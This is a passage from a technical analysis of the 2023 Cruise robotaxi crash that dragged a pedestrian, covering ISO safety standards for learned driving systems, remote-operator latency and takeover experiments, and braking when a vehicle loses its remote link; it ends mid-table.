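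Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. This one stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. According to Luu's detailed notes on the investigation, the car's systems flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car therefore stopped dragging the pedestrian because it had wrongly diagnosed a hardware fault, and its software never recognised the person underneath. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that this mode slows the car gradually. The stop took three seconds, whereas firm braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped the car from 7.7 mph in just over one.

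The pull-over was designed as a fail-safe response that ends the trip and takes the car out of traffic. It is safe only if the software can detect what is around and underneath the car. Detection is least reliable just after a collision, because people may be lying on the ground too close for the sensors to detect, and the sensors may be damaged. Koopman's rule is that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous.

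A car needs much less information to stay put than to pull over, although staying put leaves it exposed to traffic from behind. The investigation does not explain why Cruise preferred its cars to pull over after a side impact. Koopman suggests that months of public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the choice.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. They acted only when a car requested help, and did not drive the cars or continuously supervise their driving (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). The robotaxi sent a request after the collision but started to pull over without waiting for an answer.

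Within seconds of the impact, the centre also received a three-second video clip. In Koopman's timeline, the staff had live video and sound within five seconds, while the car was still moving. One operator later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another reported seeing that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Both statements come from a Cruise employee's interview notes, and Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator. Cruise's chief operating officer instead wrote, in a message Luu reproduces, that the car moved before the remote staff connected.

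Remote operators could not have prevented the movement on either account, because the car stood still for only 0.05 seconds. They could have shortened it only if they connected early enough. Exponent assumes that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. An operator who connected five seconds after the impact and reacted as quickly would have sent a stop command at seven or eight seconds, when the car was already slowing down by itself. An operator who connected at two seconds would have sent it at four or five, early enough to shorten the dragging.

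No person could have judged the accident to be a minor collision in 0.05 seconds, although one passage in Quinn Emanuel's report could suggest that a human approved the pull-over. The passage states that remote assistance had characterised the accident as a minor collision, so pulling over was permissible. Luu quotes the meeting notes behind it as saying only "Detected as a minor collision", which is consistent with the car's own software having made the classification.

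The remote staff nevertheless had information that the software failed to use. The pedestrian's lower legs were visible in the left side camera from the collision until the final stop. The camera was working but the software misinterpreted the scene, so an operator looking at the same images could have recognised the legs. An operator who relies on the car's sensors can't be an independent check when a sensor fails, but can be much more independent when the software misinterprets a good image.

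The operator could have used this advantage if the car had been designed to stay still until someone cleared it to move. If the operator had needed half a minute to decide, the car would have blocked the lane for that time. Koopman recommends such a brief wait after any detected collision, even under public pressure to clear the road.

Such a rule would still depend on the operator's judgement and on what happened to the information afterwards. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor at 9:49 pm and did not upgrade it until 11:31 pm, although the remote staff had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. Once the car had stopped for good, rescuers used the remote link to ask the staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian,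 who survived with severe injuries.

### The recall and the end of the service

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that, according to Cruise, would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

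Cruise estimated that this defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its cars averaged 10 mph in the city, that is once every 1 million to 10 million hours, or 10 to 100 times as often as ISO 26262 allows for random hardware failures at ASIL D. That limit does not apply to this kind of error, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale, but it shows that an event Cruise's chief executive called an "edge case" can be far too frequent by the standards of safety engineering.

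NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation on 14 January 2025 because the recall had addressed the defect and Cruise had ceased operations, with none of its automated driving systems left on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

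### Whether machine learning was to blame

Exponent says that Cruise used deep learning to predict the movements of other road users. Before the impact, the car accelerated towards the crosswalk because this model predicted that the pedestrian would be gone. The pull-over came from the collision software, which compared sensor data with a threshold, looked up a tracked position and selected a programmed response. The public version of the analysis does not say whether a learned component produced the faulty track, and most of its description of the perception system is blacked out. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the numbered version of the recall notice, lists the cause of the defect as "not reported".

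The software pulled the car over because it misjudged where the pedestrian was. It also repeatedly failed to classify the pedestrian as a pedestrian, which looks like a typical error of a learned system, but Exponent rules this out as a cause. The collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, so the missing label did not change the response.

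According to Koopman, the software had apparently not been trained on images of legs sticking out from under a car. This might explain why it did not detect the person during the pull-over, but not why it began the pull-over. None of these sources attributes the software's misjudgment of the impact to a learned component. A blocked view, a programmed rule and a wrong map label would together be enough to cause it.

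### Errors without a fault

The crash is still relevant to learned driving systems because working hardware produced a wrong output. Exponent found no vehicle, sensor, actuator or computer failure, and no software fault, that could have contributed to the crash. Technicians had recalibrated the right front camera that morning, and tests confirmed that the problem was solved.

Cruise defined five "degraded states" for handling failures. In the mildest, a car with a harmless malfunction finished its shift. In the third, it pulled over, and in the fifth, after a total loss of its main driving functions, it stopped quickly in its lane. Each response began when the car detected a malfunction. The robotaxi was in none of these states when it hit the pedestrian, and entered one only when the trapped pedestrian's body disturbed its wheel speeds.

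The reaction times in ISO 26262 also start from a fault that the system can detect. In the taxi example, the monitor detected that the main computer had stopped communicating. If the computer's neural network instead misclassified a person lying on the road as a shadow, the computer would keep sending well-formed steering commands on time, and its memory checks would pass. The monitor would detect no fault, so the fault reaction would not start.

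Duplicating the computer does not help much, because two identical computers running the same network on the same image will make the same mistakes, and comparing their outputs will not reveal them. A second network with different training data and sensors is more likely to disagree with the first. But both may still fail on a scene missing from both training sets, which would be a dependent failure even though no part had broken.

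Learned systems also fit poorly into the development process that ISO 26262 sets out. Engineers normally write requirements for software, then check that the code meets them. Nobody can write down everything a pedestrian might look like, so developers train a neural network on examples. Training produces a very large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement that an assessor could check. The standard remains useful for the chips, power supplies and conventional software around the network, which can all fail in ordinary ways.

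### How the newer standards treat these errors

ISO 21448, published in 2022 and titled for the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise because the specification omits something or the system does not perform well enough in some situation. In the standard's terms, these two shortcomings are "functional insufficiencies", and the circumstances that expose them are "triggering conditions". Koopman cites the standard in arguing that Cruise needed to look beyond defects in the narrow sense.

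The specification allowed the car to pull over without checking for people under it, and the tracking did not perform well enough at very short range. Cruise's recall report describes the triggering condition as a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path" of the car.

Under ISO 21448, engineers must search for such conditions before release and keep looking for new ones after the cars are on the road. That search depends on which scenarios they take seriously. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the day after the crash Cruise employees described questions about anticipating another driver's collision as an "insane hypothetical".

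During a journey, the standard's remedies include restricting the function and handing control to a driver. Both require the system to detect that it has reached its limits, and the second also requires a driver. Brettin and colleagues note that the standard's definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify who brings the vehicle there. The definition therefore neither excludes a remote human nor gives one a role.

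ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies the same thinking to individual AI components. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", where a component works as built but its output is not good enough. The trade publication All About Industries compares such a component to a map with a road missing, which is incomplete but not defective. The publication lists run-time safeguards and monitoring in operation among the evidence a manufacturer needs, along with data, architecture and test results. ISO's table of contents for the draft also includes sections on setting thresholds and on architectural measures for AI systems.

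ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI elements outside the vehicle that can affect its safety. These could include control-centre software that highlights objects on an operator's screen or drafts an answer for the operator to confirm. The operator is not an AI element, so the specification's methods for assessing networks do not establish how often the operator will be right.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing complete automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, which treated the minimal risk manoeuvre as a capability of the system itself, as Brettin and colleagues point out. On that reading, the car must be able to end a trip without the remote human, as at SAE Level 4. Cruise's car nominally met this requirement, since it carried out the manoeuvre without help, but it had no way to recognise that the manoeuvre had become unsafe.

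### When a system should ask for help

If a learned system requests human help only when its confidence is low, it won't request help in scenes that it misinterprets with high confidence, which can happen when an image differs greatly from the training data. Waymo's low threshold for requests has the same limitation. Developers can add a separate monitor to detect unfamiliar images or disagreement between sensors, but a more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms.

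False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. A monitor that checks the scene ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Waymo's figures for February 2026 were 3,000 cars and 70 assistants on duty. In a fleet that size, one false alarm per 100,000 checks would produce about 1,080 false requests an hour. Each assistant would receive one roughly every four minutes, on top of the genuine requests. Reducing the rate to one in a million checks would make the load easy to handle, but the monitor would then miss more real errors.

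An event could also trigger the request, regardless of how confident the software is. A collision is a good trigger because it is rare and leaves physical traces. NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, and only five involved a collision. Keeping the car still after each of these would have caused very little disruption, even with some extra stops after contact with bins or traffic cones.

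In San Francisco, several events could have triggered such a rule. The software had lost track of a pedestrian moments earlier, braked for an unidentified object that it treated as a possible person, and registered an impact. The anti-lock brakes had activated as the front wheel ran over the pedestrian. These events were reason enough for somebody to look before the car moved, whether or not the software identified the person under it. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

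Brettin and colleagues (2026) propose a more general criterion, which defines a vehicle's permitted operating conditions by whether it can still perform an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre. They apply the same limit to automated driving and to remote operation. A system that follows this criterion must seek help or stop while it can still stop safely. Brettin and colleagues add that even an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data into driving commands without separate modules, must contain the necessary capabilities implicitly. Engineers can therefore ask whether the car can currently locate nearby people, even if no single part of the network is responsible for doing so.

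The criterion is hard to apply because the car has to assess its own capability with the same sensors, and often the same software, that it uses to drive. Cruise's car had working brakes, a data link and a lane it could stop in. Any check of its equipment would have found it capable of pulling over. Only a check of whether it had located the pedestrian would have shown that it could not do so safely.

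## Experiments on how fast and how well remote operators take over

In San Francisco, a remote operator who connected to the Cruise robotaxi after two seconds could have shortened the dragging of the pedestrian, but after five seconds could have done little. Most experiments test how well people who are already at the controls drive over a delayed video link. Fewer measure how long a person needs to understand a street that has just appeared on a screen.

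### From the request to the car's response

A remote answer takes seven steps.

| Step | What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The ADS detects that it needs help and sends a message | A fraction of a second, or forever if the ADS detects no problem |
| Queue | The request waits for a free operator | Nothing if someone is free, minutes if one event stops many cars |
| Video | Images travel from the car to the operator's screen | About 0.1 to 0.3 s on average |
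| Understanding | The operator works out where the car is and what is around it | Seconds |
| Decision | The operator chooses an answer and enters it | From under a second for a yes or no to much longer for a drawn path |
| Command | The answer travels back to the car | About 0.1 to 0.25 s on average |
| Action | The ADS checks the answer, and the car moves, steers or brakes | 4.6 s to stop from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² |

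Only the video and command steps depend mainly on the network. Senator Markey asked the companies how long it takes from a car's request until a human begins to interact with it, which would include time spent in the queue. Those that gave figures mostly reported transmission delays instead. Waymo came closest to answering, with an average of a "matter of seconds" from the request to the delivery of the advice.

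### The delays that companies report

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) combines the companies' letters with figures they supplied later.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
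| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car travels about 4 m during a 300 ms round trip, which is Waymo's US latency figure counted in both directions. If "a matter of seconds" means three seconds, the car travels about 42 m before the answer arrives.

In the earlier example of the taxi whose main computer fails, the on-board fallback computer takes control in about the time a signal takes to travel to a remote operator and back. If the operator's response arrived after three seconds, the taxi would already have slowed to about 20 km/h and would stop in less than 6 m. Without the fallback computer, the taxi would have left its lane almost two seconds before the response arrived.

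The fault-tolerant time interval in that example was just over one second. Subtracting the round trip leaves about 0.7 seconds for the operator to understand the scene and decide, and the car would still need time to respond. A perfect network would save only 4 of the 42 m, because the operator accounts for most of the response time.

### Where the 300 ms limit comes from

The senator's office warns that a delay of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that neither research nor federal rules have established a limit for remote assistance. The 300 ms figure comes from a simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues (2019), in which 28 people drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. According to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), people drove about as well at 150 ms as with no added delay. At 300 ms they drove clearly worse, especially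 when steering around traffic cones, although they often coped in simpler or slower tasks.

The study compared three settings, so it did not locate a threshold. The threshold could lie anywhere between 150 and 300 ms and could differ from task to task. The study also measured how well people steered while they were already driving, so it provides little evidence about how quickly someone can take over a car they were not watching.

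Comparing the limit with the companies' one-way figures can mislead, because a remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to go back. Waymo's round-trip delay is about 300 ms from its American centres and 500 ms from the Philippines, and Motional's is 380 ms. May Mobility's worst case could reach one second if both directions were slow at once. Of these developers, only Tesla, which gave no figures, lets its staff drive a car remotely. Staff at the others may give advice based on an old picture, but this matters little if the car is waiting and checks the advice against its current surroundings.

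### Later experiments found no single limit

Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, compared four experiments on how delay affects remote drivers. In the first three, 114 people drove a simulated route through a town and along country roads with total delays between 74 and 289 ms. They met five hazards in each setting, including a child who ran out from behind a bus. The researchers told 26 of them what the delay was. Of the other 88, only three said they had felt a delay. Others blamed stiff brakes, oversensitive steering or their own tiredness. Those who did not know about the delay adapted their driving as much as those who did.

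In the fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real car on a test track near Stockholm's Arlanda airport, from a control station 36 km away. They followed lines, drove a slalom, reversed into a mock loading dock and parked, with delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most noticed that something had changed at the longest delay, but one person noticed no difference at all.

Jernberg and Andersson conclude that people can manage delays of up to 289 ms after a short learning period, even when unexpected events occur. But each participant drove the same route several times and could remember the hazards. One reported braking wherever they knew a car would appear. An operator who connects to a vehicle on an unfamiliar street doesn't know the hazards in advance. The test track also had no other traffic.

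The drivers did not notice the delay, which is a safety problem because people who don't know their video is delayed have no reason to leave a larger gap. The equipment can compensate by displaying the delay or limiting the vehicle's speed. Tesla says its cars check the connection quality before they accept direct control, which can begin only from a standstill.

Jernberg and Andersson show that earlier researchers disagree widely about how much delay is acceptable. Some found that performance suffered above 170 ms, while others considered 250 or 300 ms manageable, and some accepted 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed. Above 700 ms, continuous driving appears impossible in any scenario.

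Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure delay. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues built a simulator in which 25 people drove past a rolling box, pedestrians leaving a bus, a construction site and a faulty railway barrier. The drivers had a steering wheel, pedals and three 55-inch screens. Before adding any delay, the team found that a steering movement took 413 ms to produce a visible change on the screen, although the whole video system ran on one workstation. Adding 100 or 300 ms brought the totals to roughly 500 and 700 ms.

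An experiment labelled "300 ms" can therefore involve a total delay of more than 600 ms if the label covers only the delay the researchers added. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also describe Neumeier's delays as additional, so the total in that study may also have been higher. The same doubt applies to the companies' figures. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, which may leave out the time taken by cameras, video compression and screens.

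The Munich researchers also reduced the video from 9,000 kbit/s in the best condition to 2,000 or 500 kbit/s. With 300 ms of added delay and video at 2,000 kbit/s, people drove at practically the same speed as in the best condition, within a margin of 2 km/h. With video at 500 kbit/s, they drove more slowly. The longer delay also made them correct their steering more often.

Drivers had 2.29 times as many crashes with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, which is compatible with anything from almost a third fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. In one of the conditions with 100 ms of added delay, people crashed about once in every four drives. The route was packed with hazards, but average speeds estimated from the statistical model were only 20 to 23 km/h, so the study can't show that such delays are safe at 50 km/h.

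Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put more weight on heart rate, which rose with delay and with poorer video, and suggest using it to warn of overload. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their results table shows both heart rate and the interval between heartbeats increasing, even though a faster heart has shorter intervals.

People can hide the effect of a delay by slowing down or steering more cautiously. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) avoided this by replacing the human with a fixed automatic controller in a simulated lane-keeping task, repeated 30 times at each of six delay settings. Some settings delayed only the video, and others also delayed the commands. Lane keeping worsened nonlinearly, so equal increases in delay did not cause equal increases in error. Using a fixed controller isolates the network's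 effect on the control loop, whereas experiments with people also measure how well they compensate.

### How long it takes to understand the scene

In these driving experiments, participants were usually already at the controls when a hazard appeared. The same is true of *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators’ performance in inter-urban conditions*, in which 72 people followed a car that suddenly braked, with delays of up to 250 ms. Such a task measures a driver's reaction but not the time a newly connected operator needs to find out which way the car is facing, why it stopped and what is behind it.

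The nearest substitute is research on drivers who sit in an automated car and take over when it asks them to. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of these studies, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 10 m in the shortest of these times, 38 m in the average and 275 m in the longest. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

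Adding Waymo's 300 ms round trip to the average of 2.72 seconds gives about three seconds, but a remote operator will probably need longer. An operator who has just accepted a request lacks the advantages of a driver in the car, who can feel it move, can look over a shoulder and may have seen the road a moment earlier.

A person can act quickly without having understood the scene. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work showing that takeover time alone is not enough to judge safety, because mental load and understanding affect how well people drive afterwards. It also notes that most studies report average times, which do not show how slow the slowest responses are.

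How quickly a remote operator understands a scene is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe understanding directly. They usually call it situation awareness, which means perceiving what is nearby, grasping what it means and anticipating what will happen next. One way to test it is to interrupt the task and ask questions about the scene. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that this works on a closed circuit but not on public roads, where they recommend eye tracking and observer ratings. They also advise asking about the road's slope and the car's speed, which drivers normally sense through their bodies.

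Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that remote operators differ enough from drivers in the car to need separate coverage in the standard descriptions of automated driving. In experiments by Mutzenich (2022), adding rear-view video made people's situation awareness worse. When people watched 360-degree videos, they made faster and more accurate choices with a head-mounted display than with an ordinary screen. They were watching recordings and not controlling a car, so the results concern perception more than driving.

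### Braking without feeling the car

Some of the best evidence on trained people comes from Las Vegas, where Vay runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) reports on 25 trainees at Vay, where Hans works. They drove 14,292 km on city streets with speed limits of at most 35 mph, only in daylight and without rain. Safety drivers in the cars intervened 183 times because of the trainees' driving, about once every 78 km. This count excludes technical failures and situations that other road users caused.

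Most interventions prevented fairly minor problems. In 104 cases, the trainee had forced other road users to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or had committed a minor violation, such as failing to stop at a stop sign. Only two interventions were in the categories with a significant chance of damage to the car.

*Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines the same interventions more closely and finds that 35 of them happened because the trainee braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light. Drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience accounted for 27 of these. In 25 of the 27 cases, they recognised the sign or light and called it out but did not brake adequately. In the other two, they were concentrating on other road users and did not react.

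These drivers understood the situation and made the right decision, but misjudged how hard or how early to brake. In a car, people judge braking partly by the pressure of the seat belt and the tilt of the body. A remote driver has to judge it from flat pictures and instruments. Hans and Adamy surveyed 19 remote drivers, and 11 named braking as a challenge. To make up for some of the missing sensations, Vay's screens show the forces acting on the car and its planned path. One driver with more than 1,000 km of experience reported releasing the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary.

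Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 km and then levelled off. Vay's drivers get this practice because they drive all day, but operators who only rescue stuck cars would get it much more slowly. If each rescue moved the car 50 m, an operator would need 8,000 rescues to cover 400 km. A company that keeps remote driving as a last resort therefore has to provide most of the practice in training.

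### Advising several cars at once

Most robotaxi companies use remote assistance, but researchers have tested it much less than remote driving (direct control). *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) lists ten evaluations of direct control but only one each of waypoint guidance and perception modification. The single comparison of direct control with drawing a path for the car found that drawing a path was less affected by network delay but took longer.

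Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested three kinds of remote assistance with 23 people who had never done this work. They guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks by drawing a path with the mouse, clicking a series of points or choosing from paths the system offered. One to four cars requested help at once, and the participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. The simulation did not include network delay.

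The cars approached at about 120 km/h with 200 m of planned path remaining, so the participant had six seconds before the first car ran out of path. A car that received no instructions stopped and held up the traffic behind it.

The number of inputs explains much of the result. At the initial zoom level, guiding one car over the 600 m took at least ten drawn sections, seven rounds of clicking points or three choices among the offered paths. To guide four cars in 120 seconds, a participant therefore had to draw a section every 3 seconds, click a round of points about every 4 seconds or choose a path every 10 seconds. Participants missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw.

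Participants also left cars standing for longer while they worked on others. The interface could show two cars at once, but participants could control only one, and with several requests they spent more than a quarter of their viewing time on the second picture. On a 20-point questionnaire, they rated their workload 5.5 with one car and 9.5 with four. At each switch, an operator has to recall what the other car was doing and check what has changed, so an operator who alternates between four cars may have to rebuild an understanding of each scene several times.

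Participants made the fewest errors when choosing from paths the system offered, and they preferred this method. The experiment did not measure whether they would reject a bad path.

### Low alertness and ready-made answers

People find it hard to stay attentive when nothing happens. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) describes two risks for remote operators, who may have too little to do while monitoring and then too much during a takeover. Waymo avoids the first risk because its staff answer requests and do not watch cars that haven't asked for help. However, this means they are unfamiliar with the scene when a request arrives. An operator who had been watching the car would know how it got into that situation, but only if they had been paying attention.

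Grabbe and colleagues estimate that an operator who chooses between possible paths or intervenes in a manoeuvre has an error probability between 0.01 and 0.3, depending on time pressure and how long the problem lasts. They took these values from Swain and Guttmann's handbook for nuclear power plants because suitable data on remote operators did not exist. At the upper end, the operator would fail in three cases out of ten, which is too often for even a C2 controllability rating. Even the lower end, one error in a hundred, is too high for the taxi's safety target.

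Their calculation also shows that adding an operator can shorten the time between failures. Suppose that a car needs help every 20 minutes, each case takes 5 minutes to resolve and the operator fails once an hour. If the service needs both the car and the operator to work, it runs for an average of 14 minutes between failures, compared with 20 for the car alone. An operator can lengthen the time between failures only if the car and the operator can each keep the service going without the other. Grabbe and colleagues note that designers have not provided for this so far.

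Having the car propose an answer saves time but brings another risk. Motional's cars send the operator a plan to approve or replace, and May Mobility's staff also approve choices that the car proposes. People tend to accept suggestions from a machine that has usually been right, a habit psychologists call automation bias. If 99 out of 100 proposals are good, an operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time and faster than a careful colleague.

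Ordinary performance checks would rarely detect this. Waymo assesses its agents by correctness and handling time, and its team leads review a sample of their work. A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about one bad proposal. A company could instead insert known bad proposals into recorded cases and count how many its staff reject. Giving Colley and colleagues' participants the same test would have shown whether the quickest method was also the most likely to let errors through.

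### What these experiments cannot show about trained staff

Many of the simulator studies used students and other young volunteers. The average age was 27.5 in Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' study and 23.9 in Colley and colleagues' study. The Munich team argues that future operators will also be young and used to technology. But these volunteers lacked the training that companies provide, which lasts about 60 days at Motional. At Waymo, agents must pass a test for each type of request before answering it. Trained staff would probably do better with the controls and in familiar situations, as the learning curve in Las Vegas suggests.

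People may also perform better in simulator experiments than they would at work, because they know that something is about to happen and attend to the task only for a short time. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cut their programme from ten drives to five because they considered the first participant's session, which lasted up to three hours, too long. Colley and colleagues' sessions took about 80 minutes. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, while May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. None of the experiments tested someone in the eleventh hour of a night shift, after hundreds of routine requests.

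The samples are also too small to reveal rare errors. By the calculation used earlier for controllability, researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure to demonstrate a success rate of 99.9%. The 25 people in Munich completed 125 drives in total.

The companies could estimate that number much more accurately with records they already have. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and its fleet makes more than 400,000 paid trips a week. It could use those logs to calculate how long the slowest 1% of answers take and how often the agents are wrong. Waymo has published neither figure, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene.

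## Losing the connection in a construction site

The experiments on remote driving slowed the link or degraded the video, but a mobile connection can also fail completely. Brettin and colleagues (2026) examine what happens if it fails where the ADS cannot drive on its own. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through before the ADS takes over again. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS is somewhere it was not designed to drive.

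Brettin and colleagues call losing the connection in a construction site an undefined state, because nobody has specified what the car should do. It could hit workers or another vehicle. It could also brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it, which would be worse on a motorway than in a city. A manufacturer can make a connection failure less likely by using several mobile networks at once, but it can't rule one out because it doesn't control the masts or how many people use them.

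J3016 gives little guidance on such cases. It mentions a "failure mitigation strategy" for them, such as stopping in the lane, but distinguishes this strategy from reaching a minimal risk condition and does not cover it further.

### Inside or outside the ODD

Brettin and colleagues find a problem whether the construction site is inside or outside the ADS's ODD. If it is inside, the ADS can take over when the link fails, but it should also be able to drive through the site unaided, so it is unclear why the car needs an operator. The ADS would also have to run on standby throughout remote driving, which uses a lot of energy for little benefit.

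If the site is outside the ODD, a remote operator is useful, but if the connection is lost, only the ADS that needed help could take over. Companies and researchers often describe remote operation as a way to extend an ADS's ODD. On this argument, the extension lasts only as long as the connection. A change in the weather can cause the same problem, such as when it starts to rain while an operator is advising a car that cannot drive in rain.

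The first half of this dilemma is less convincing than the second. An ADS can be inside its ODD and still need help to continue, as with the empty bag in SAE International's example. Its makers designed it to stop in front of an object it cannot identify, and the operator's advice then lets it continue the trip. If the link fails, the car stays where it is, which is acceptable if it has stopped somewhere safe.

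The second half is hard to avoid under direct control, because the car's own perception and planning may not be working at all. Something on board still has to stop the car, and the simplest option is an automatic brake.

### What happens behind a car that simply brakes

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this response. They extracted about 186,000 moments of one vehicle following another from drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h speed limit. In each simulation, the front vehicle loses its link and brakes to a standstill, either at 3.41 m/s² or at half that rate. The stronger rate is close to the 3 m/s² that the taxi's fallback computer used in the worked example.

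The driver behind carries on for a fixed reaction time and then brakes. In one version, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². The other version uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula from traffic research that adjusts the braking to the gap and the speeds, so the driver often brakes more gently.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s²: constant braking behind | Same, intelligent driver model | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s²: constant braking behind | Same, intelligent driver model |
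|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

The percentages are the share of starting moments that ended in a collision. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide whenever the gap between them, measured in seconds, is shorter than the reaction time of the driver behind. At 50 km/h and a reaction time of two seconds, that means any gap under about 28 m. The first column of results therefore mainly reflects how closely people follow each other in a city. In roughly half of the recorded moments, the gap was less than two seconds.

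This also explains why harder braking by both vehicles makes little difference. With both braking at 6.5 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, the intelligent driver model gave a collision rate of 10.3%, compared with 8.7% at the lower braking rate.

By the same calculation, with equal braking and a reaction time of two seconds, the relative speed at impact is at most 3.41 × 2 = 6.8 m/s, or about 25 km/h. SAE's guidance for hazard ratings assigns at least S1, the lowest class with injuries, to rear impacts above a threshold between 4 and 10 km/h. A truck behind the car would make the injuries worse and could push even an empty car onto the pavement.

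The longer reaction times are pessimistic for a typical driver. American road designers use 2.5 seconds, and a study that Brettin, Braun and colleagues cite uses 2 seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, so many people would presumably react sooner. The percentages are also not crash rates, because many of the starting moments show the same two vehicles a fraction of a second apart, and the simulation does not include how often a link fails or how often another vehicle is close behind.

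Suppose a remotely driven car loses its link and brakes suddenly once in 1,000 hours, someone is following in a quarter of these cases, and 8% of those end in a collision. This gives one collision in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about seven a year. Human drivers also brake suddenly, but usually for a reason the driver behind can see, such as a child stepping into the road. Nobody outside the car can see a lost link, so Brettin and colleagues count these collisions as additional to those that already happen.

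The recorded street was straight, so the simulation did not need to include steering. Lanes in a construction site often shift sideways, so a car that brakes in a straight line could leave its lane before it stops. But traffic there is often slow. At 10 km/h, a car braking at 3.41 m/s² stops in little more than a metre, and a vehicle following at the same speed would cause a minor impact. The case against plain braking is therefore strong for a remotely driven car in flowing traffic, but much weaker for one that an operator is guiding at little more than walking pace.

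Ordinary driver-assistance functions cannot take over when the car loses its connection to the remote driver. Automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from an imminent collision, and lane-keeping functions need a driver to supervise them.

### Keeping a corridor clear

An operator can also choose the stopping path before the link fails. *Teleoperated road vehicles* (Tang, Vetter and colleagues, 2014) proposed this because nobody can predict when a connection will drop. Its "free corridor" is the area the car would cover if it immediately began full braking. The operator sees this area drawn on the video and has to keep it free of obstacles. If the link fails, the car brakes along that path without needing to interpret the scene.

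The dissertation *Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles* (Tang Chen, 2015) calculates the corridor from the car's speed, the curve it is following, the grip of the road and the time the car needs to detect that the link has failed. Tests in simulation and with an experimental vehicle showed that the concept could stop a car along the intended path.

The length of the corridor depends strongly on speed and braking. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to detect the failure, the corridor has these lengths:

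| Braking | At 20 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
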